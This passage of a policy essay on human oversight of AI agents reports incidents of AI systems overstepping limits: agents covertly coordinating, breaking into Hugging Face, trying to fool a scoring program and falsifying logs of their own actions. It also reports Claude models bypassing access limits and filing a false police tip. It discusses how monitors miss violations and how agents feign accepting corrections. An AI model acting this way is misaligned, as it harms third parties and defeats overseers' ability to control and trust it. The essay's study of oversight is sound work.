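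People who oversee software agents review a stream of small requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests for permission. Nobody knows how many users read the requests first, and a careful user would also approve most of them, since most are harmless. But people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Dangerous requests from a well-trained agent are probably much rarer than one in a hundred.

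### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 standard deviations over people alone when people outperformed the AI, but a loss of 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

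In one experiment, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%; together they reached 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored only 69%, because people overruled the AI too often when it was right. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, combining people and AI also tends to work for creating content. Overseers mostly make decisions, the kind of task where Vaccaro and colleagues found performance losses.

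The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so more tasks probably resemble the hotel reviews. This is a reason to keep people from routinely second-guessing an accurate system, but it doesn't justify removing a supervisor who can halt a faulty one.

### When the law requires a human

The law often requires human oversight without asking whether it works. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found two faults. People are unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies then make matters worse, because the promise of oversight gives agencies a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that they could not otherwise defend. Part of the difficulty is workload. Overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Green says in Hindi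 (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. In a phased framework, this would be a criterion for advancement that applies to the overseers. The drawback is that an agency may keep a bad system run by tired officials while it collects evidence about a better one, so a fair version would hold the existing system to the same standard.

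When human oversight fails, the person nearest the system can become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but Elish argues that blaming the nearest person protects the technology and the company behind it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez did neglect her job, but people are bad at that job, and Uber had removed safeguards against such lapses.

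The best-known legal duty of oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. Their makers must design them so that the people in charge can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
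- stop the system safely.

For most systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give the work to people with the necessary training and authority.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies time to test their overseers, though Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The duty to remain aware of automation bias looks particularly weak, because Skitka's students knew the aid was fallible and the Pakistani doctors had taken a training course, yet both groups still showed the bias.

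### What went unnoticed in 2026

People overseeing many AI agents may not know which activity to check, whereas a radiologist knows which scan to look at. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a hacking test, with some safeguards turned off, and believed that each agent was isolated from the rest. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

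OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the AI attack on Hugging Face, according to the company's own incident report and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving one another messages; some reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
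| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, made repairs and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in |
| 14–21 July | Continued inside OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on the 16th; an alert on the 19th led OpenAI to its own agents; it told the public on the 21st |

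On 17 July OpenAI even asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The agents had obtained passwords, some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

The staff who handled the June alert could have stopped the test, but they did not understand what they were looking at. Meaningful human control requires that understanding as well as the ability to stop a system. OpenAI concedes that the significance of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents, and that earlier signals could have prompted an earlier response.

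The incident was hard to interpret even afterwards. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some record of their own actions. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), these falsifications were small experiments that were easy to spot, and the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But a framework that bases decisions on logs should require that they be kept where agents can't access them.

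Anthropic's incidents were smaller, but some took longer to find. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light only in August, while staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. The review found no other case as severe. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 770,000 hours, or some 400 years of full-time work.

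A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude running commands on a server it should have left alone, submitting a sensitive form, and bypassing limits on access to data and web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and in most of them Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

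One of the forms, which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted on 18 July, was a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. A spam filter therefore prevented the harm, rather than the people in charge of the test. The police criticised the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

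Outside testers have had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and its actions affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

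On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that it believes AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. It said it was "highly uncertain" about this, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It sees no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute labels its warning a forecast, but it has tested the models itself and sells none of them, which makes the warning harder to dismiss than a developer's.

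### How could a commander lose control?

Soldiers would have to oversee such agents under worse conditions, with an enemy trying to mislead both them and the machine. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, lists six ways in which control over a military AI agent can fail while a person is nominally in charge:

- the agent interprets an ambiguous order differently from the commander, perhaps because an enemy has planted false information;
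- it acknowledges a correction but replans so that its behaviour hardly changes;
- it gives its own evidence more weight than the commander's judgement;
- it takes many small, authorised steps that add up to something irreversible;
- it works alone for so long that the commander's picture of it is out of date;
- one compromised agent in a group sets off defensive reactions in the others, until none of them responds properly to correction.

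The second causes the most trouble for a framework that counts human interventions, because the log would record a correction as given and accepted. Sahoo proposes comparing how much behaviour changes after a correction with how much it should have changed. Each agent also gets a budget for actions that are hard to undo, and must pause for new permission once it has used up the budget. If it misses a scheduled check-in with its operator, it may take only reversible actions.

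In the worked example, eight surveillance drones monitor a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data about a target, and the commander tells them to ignore it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The overall control score, which is the lowest of six measures, falls to 0.58, and all eight drones lose permission to do anything irreversible.

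Taking the lowest measure is sensible, but Sahoo invented the mission and its numbers, so they illustrate the method but don't show that it works. The commander in the example is right about the target, but one of the six measures treats any gap between the agent's beliefs and the operator's as a loss of control, so it would fall just as far if the drone were right and the commander wrong.

### What could help?

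Researchers have tested better interfaces more than any other remedy, with mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference. Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's seems to help. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, although participants liked the most effective designs least. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people also need feedback to learn when to trust the system. It notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has a well-documented benefit. A hospital could have a radiologist and an AI system read each scan separately, then combine their judgements.

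A second remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to a restricted area of the computer, where it could work freely, cut its requests for permission by 84% in internal use. Nobody seems to have tested whether users examine the remaining requests more carefully. Wolfe's results suggest that they might if a larger share of those requests were dangerous. His group also found in 2007 that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced later misses, which supports the use of planted drills.

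AI can do much of the monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now runs a classifier during its tests to sort actions into permitted and suspect ones. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after the attack.

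The available measurements suggest that such monitors are useful but often miss violations. A classifier that Anthropic built for Claude Code missed about 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. When the AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review transcripts with known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. In OpenAI's earlier tests, reading the chain of thought had helped monitors considerably. Perhaps reading a model's stated reasons can also lead a reviewer to excuse what it did. Two independent monitors that each missed 19% would together miss fewer than 4%, but monitors built on similar models are likely to miss the same violations.

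The remaining idea is to slow the agents down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed or paused some training and releases. Those pauses gave the companies time to repair their defences but did not test whether people supervise slower agents better. Sahoo's pauses for fresh permission occur only in the invented mission.

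Slowing agents down might make them easier for people to monitor. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack posted about 13,500 messages and files a day. A person who read one every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880. By this rough calculation, a single reader who knew the message board existed could have kept up if the agents had worked at about a fifth of the speed.

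## Do the stages hold under commercial and international competition?

A company that slowed its agents to a fifth of their speed would fall behind any rival that ran its agents at full speed. Every rule that slows work down has this problem, which a simple game can illustrate.

Two developers, A and B, each have a model ready for the next phase, but neither has met the advancement criterion. Each can proceed now or wait until it meets the criterion. In the table, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets.

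| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by waiting. If B proceeds, A gets 2 by proceeding and 1 by waiting. So A does better by proceeding, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both proceed and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited.

Now suppose an inspector has probability *q* of catching a developer that proceeds early, and a regulator then imposes a penalty *F*. Proceeding is worth 4 − *qF* if the other developer waits and 2 − *qF* if it doesn't. Either way, waiting becomes the better choice once *qF* exceeds 1, the value of the head start. The penalty must therefore exceed 2 if the inspector catches half of all violations, and 20 if the inspector catches one in twenty.

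The regulator can block the offending model for longer than the time the developer gained, without having to estimate what the head start is worth. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the block has to last more than twice as long as the head start, assuming a developer loses as much from a week's delay as it gains from a week's lead.

### What the game leaves out

Neither developer in this game loses anything if the AI turns out to be dangerous. Suppose instead that each would lose 20 points in a disaster. If one developer proceeds early, the probability of disaster is 10%, and each developer's expected loss is 2 points. If both proceed early, the probability is 12%, and the expected loss is 2.4 points each.

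| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A proceeds** | 2, −1 | −0.4, −0.4 |

A now does better by waiting if B waits, even without a penalty. But if B proceeds, A still does better by proceeding, because it faces most of the danger either way and can at least share the gains. Each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so evidence about a rival's conduct can matter more than a fine. The developers also have to agree about the danger, because one that puts the risk of proceeding alone below 5% still gains by going first.

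Developers also face the same choice with every new model. Suppose both wait until one breaches, after which neither waits again. The developer that breaches gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. If the chance of another round is always at least one half, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so a breach brings no expected benefit. The prospect of later losses may not deter a developer that believes the next model will settle the race, as a model capable of full recursive self-improvement might.

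Finally, customers, recruits and investors may reward caution. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares jumped in November when the company announced a delay to its next model. One day's trading is weak evidence that a developer can lose less from a short wait than it would in the game.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

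Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company "cannot commit to following" the recommendations alone. The main reason is essentially the game above. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

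Anthropic gave two other reasons when it announced the change. The first was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not call them safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. The second reason was that some safeguards may be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

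Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. It defines this as a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or one that coincides with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automated research.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
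- If all rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

This strategy is reasonable in the version of the game with a shared disaster. But neither promise covers the case where a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to proceed is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and its November delay makes that believable.

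The company also decides when its models count as highly capable. It has revised the definition twice since February, and under the July version a steady pace of progress does not meet it, even if progress would be much slower without AI. METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, which is close to meeting the definition. However, METR looked only at well-specified tasks, and the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

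Anthropic can fairly point out that its old policy pushed it to build better filters to block help with biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks by law. The new policy also adds a safeguard. The board and a separate body of trustees must approve any decision to go ahead that depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks.

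Even so, Anthropic kept its promise while the safeguards were affordable and withdrew it before they became very expensive. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up because he knew he would want to change course. A rival deciding whether to wait needs assurance that Anthropic will keep its promise even when it wants to change course, and a policy that the company can quickly rewrite does not provide that.

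### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

In August 2026, OpenAI became subject to its own rule on halting development. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

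| 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and monitored all of Astra's work as an agent |
| 18 August | Astra might be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
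| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient | Announced that it would release Astra soon, with its most advanced hacking abilities open only to selected testers at first |

OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that some training and evaluation already met the new requirements, while much of the rest remained paused. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when its duty to halt began. If doubt was enough to trigger the duty, it began on 7 August, and the partial pause complied with the rule only if OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard. If the duty required a firm finding, it began on 1 September, when OpenAI considered its safeguards ready. Anthropic had a similar doubt about Claude Opus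 4 in 2025 and treated it as enough to require its stricter safeguards.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but by 18 August it had not yet done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI's statements of August and September list the safeguards it added but give no separate standard that they had to meet. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI did a lot of work but cannot check whether it did enough.

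OpenAI can say a good deal in its defense. It announced its doubts in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after forming them, when it could have kept quiet. It reported great cost and delay to its research, and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI's framework has always allowed the release of models at the Critical level with sufficient safeguards, although Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release.

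OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports tests in which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, much as its agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the trick requests, leaving later filters to catch them, and a model that recognises the test as a trap will also avoid cheating.

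The final decision belonged to OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates, although the company's board can reverse it.

Also in August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, and given its subjects to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied this and told Engadget that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for the error and said the only change was that the team's head had left that post. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) kept its headline and added the denial. On either account, the team had just lost its leader when OpenAI was judging its first Critical model. The timing was poor, but this does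 not show that anyone skipped an assessment.

A more troubling New York Times report in late September revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

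OpenAI's framework also says that OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's, but it still lets the least careful developer lower the standard for a more careful one.

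### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Press accounts describe these as internal controls, internal audits, external audits and oversight by an independent board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

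The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Audits can raise the chance of detection, *q*, but if there is no penalty, *F*, then *qF* remains zero even if auditors catch every violation. Embarrassment can serve as a penalty if the auditors publish what they find. The accord also gives developers little to violate, because its four layers of auditing do not specify when a developer should stop.

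Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force. The accord was at least public, whereas *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August the White House had agreed another voluntary framework with the largest AI companies and kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers.

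California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a month's lead is worth $1 billion to a developer, the maximum fine is only a thousandth of the gain, even if every violation is caught. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. At that maximum, the EU would need to catch about two violations in three for the expected fine to match the same $1 billion gain. Both laws leave much of the framework's content to the company. In California, a developer can be fined for violating its framework but may weaken it, provided it publishes the changes and explains why.

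The history of driverless cars suggests that suspending a company's permits works better than fining it. General Motors could easily afford the $2 million that Cruise paid in fines, but Cruise could not run driverless taxis while its permits were suspended. A company could not win in California by skipping a phase, because the regulator controlled access to the roads. Amodei's proposal for an agency that can block a model would give a government similar power over AI. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to "shift incentives" and help with monitoring, in effect to raise *F* and *q*, but it leaves the details for later.

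### Rules between countries

A national regulator cannot suspend a foreign developer's permit to train models abroad. Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants that group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
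- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it. The second and third aims would help countries detect violations. But the four aims contain no capability threshold, and the G20 has no power to punish anyone. Its leaders also work by consensus, the rule that kept the weapons conference in Geneva from starting treaty negotiations. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. These standards will matter more than the aims if they specify what a developer must show before proceeding.

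US and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is a commitment to human control, but it does not limit what either country may build and includes no inspections. In July 2025 the Trump administration made winning the AI race an explicit goal, and China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

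Between two such powers, the most dependable penalty for cheating is that the other side resumes development. This can be enough if they expect to keep dealing with each other and each can detect a breach before it becomes decisive. If a secret project needs six months to gain a decisive lead, annual inspections could come too late. Chip registers and meters would therefore have to report almost continuously to deter a state that thinks it is close to winning.

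### Do phases hand the lead to rivals?

A developer that waits alone can do so for only about as long as its lead before a rival catches up. On METR's trend, if the leading model has a 27-hour task horizon, a rival three months behind has a model with a horizon of about 15 hours, and catches up in three months if the leader stands still. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The argument is stronger between countries, because a government that falls behind may also have to worry about its defence.

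The calculation assumes that the rival advances at the same speed whatever the leader does. If the rival learns by copying the leader's models and methods, a pause by the leader slows both. Amodei admits that leading the field speeds it up. Followers also copied Anthropic's safety framework, so an example of caution can spread too. The most important unknown here is probably how much of a follower's progress depends on the leader, which could differ between a rival in San Francisco and one in Beijing.

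The phases also differ in what companies and countries must give up. A shop that lets its AI agent issue refunds of only up to £50 gives up some savings, but no foreign country benefits. A country that banned training larger models would lose its lead if others ignored the ban. Competition is therefore a serious objection to a country or company halting alone, but a weak objection to limiting what an agent may do inside a business.

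There is little direct evidence so far that a developer falls behind its competitors by waiting. The known pauses lasted weeks, and after its own pause OpenAI announced a model it considered much more capable. Such short pauses cannot show what would happen if a developer waited for a year.

Critics of voluntary phases can cite the same events. Anthropic removed its unconditional promise before keeping it would have hurt the company, and OpenAI was still rewriting its framework when a model reached the highest threshold. At both companies, the executives who stood to lose from stopping also decided whether they had to stop. But the frameworks did change what the companies did. OpenAI's threshold gave it a public reason to pause work on Astra and pay for monitoring, and in OpenAI's own tests, the model it then announced was much less likely to try to break out of a test. Without any framework,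 staff who wanted a delay would have had no agreed rule to cite when arguing with colleagues who had a launch date to meet.

Voluntary rules have given developers several weeks at a time to work on safeguards, which is useful for repairing known faults. A phase that requires a year of waiting would need a penalty that developers could not treat as a business expense, and inspectors who detect violations early enough for the penalty to matter.

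## Should human control ever end?

Even if the penalties deter cheating and every developer waits until it has met the advancement criterion, AI still becomes more capable with each phase, so somebody has to decide what the last phase looks like. Designers of phased frameworks mostly agree that people should approve an AI system's actions at the start. They disagree far more about the end, and their answers fall into four groups.

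### Four possible last phases

People could keep control permanently and limit AI to what they can oversee. Altman and Brockman take this position, though their limit on superintelligence may rise over time. The best argument for permanent control is that people could still correct a mistake nobody had foreseen. It also appeals to anyone who values self-determination even where a machine would decide better. Teslo (2026) complains in *Handing over humanity* that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for self-determination.

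AI could instead remain a set of tools, with limits on the kind of system people build but not on how well it does any one job. Aguirre defends this position, and ControlAI's Phase 2 comes close to it. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks that people make the key decisions themselves. He also wants any system that acts alone to come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He thinks biologists and chemists with good tools can provide almost everything people want from AI, though he concedes that cures will take longer. His best argument is that people may lose everything by rushing, but if they wait, they can still build superintelligence once they can guarantee its safety. His last phase is therefore not necessarily permanent.

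Control could also pass gradually to AI that has earned trust. Supporters compare this to driverless cars, according to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. They say it makes little sense for people to keep driving once the machine is demonstrably safer. The blogger Scott Alexander goes further, writing that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. Zhou (2026) quotes this with dismay in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. Alexander's conclusion follows easily from his premise, but people would need a way to know the premise was true.

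Finally, people could decide not to build superintelligence. Miotti campaigns for this, and Mowshowitz considers it the only alternative less bad than handover. The argument is that people cannot stay in charge of something far more intelligent than they are, so they can only choose whether to create it.

Three of these last phases require somebody to stop everyone else from building stronger AI for as long as the phase lasts. Only a handover would relieve people of that job, because the AI in charge could do it. This considerable practical advantage makes handover the most likely result if nobody makes a choice.

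### The dispute over handover

In November 2026 the question became a public quarrel between AI companies. Teslo reported a conversation with someone building AI at a large company. The builder did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity, but he saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) reports that Teslo, in the same essay, estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. This is one writer's estimate, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is.

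On 18 November Altman told the New York Times that he and Brockman considered giving AI control a "terrible idea", and that people could cede control by accident or by design (EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026)). A week later Axios published the report by Mills, in which unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said some Anthropic employees expect people to transfer authority safely to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases this would be right. Anthropic answered that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

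Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. But Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions than AI would. An Anthropic slide, which Mowshowitz dates to 2023, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval.

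Rivals quickly distanced themselves. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called acceptance of handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, though he added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO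 pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

The distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but it does not settle the hard cases. An AI that matches one kidney to one patient is doing a task. But if every hospital in a country uses the same AI to allocate kidneys, its ranking of old patients against young ones is in effect a national policy, even if no parliament has voted on it.

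The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams does not believe the denial and finds support for handover in Amodei's writing and, more explicitly, in statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz checked the reply against Amodei's public record and found it consistent. The public record favours Amodei on the specific question of governing. Outsiders cannot check what his employees think because Axios' sources are anonymous.

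A company can also hand over its research to AI without anyone deciding to. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has warned of this and wants governments to receive reports on how much of the work companies have automated. Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2026), writes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development by the end of September, up from under 1% in February. Each step in that increase probably looked like an ordinary decision about whether Claude or a person should run the next experiment.

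Mowshowitz accuses all the companies of having no plan. Most of their leaders know that people do not want a handover, he writes, but they have nothing better to offer, so they speak vaguely of democracy and hope somebody will think of something. He examines one serious attempt at a plan, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants to keep trustworthy AIs ahead of untrustworthy ones and use them to stop the untrustworthy ones from becoming strong enough to endanger the world. Barak accepts that people will lose control on the present path. His scheme needs a limit on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set one.

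Mowshowitz is right that nobody has published a complete plan for controlling superintelligence. But the halt he prefers has a similar gap, since no plan for one includes a way for governments to enforce it once dangerous models need little computing power.

### The case for deferring to trusted AI

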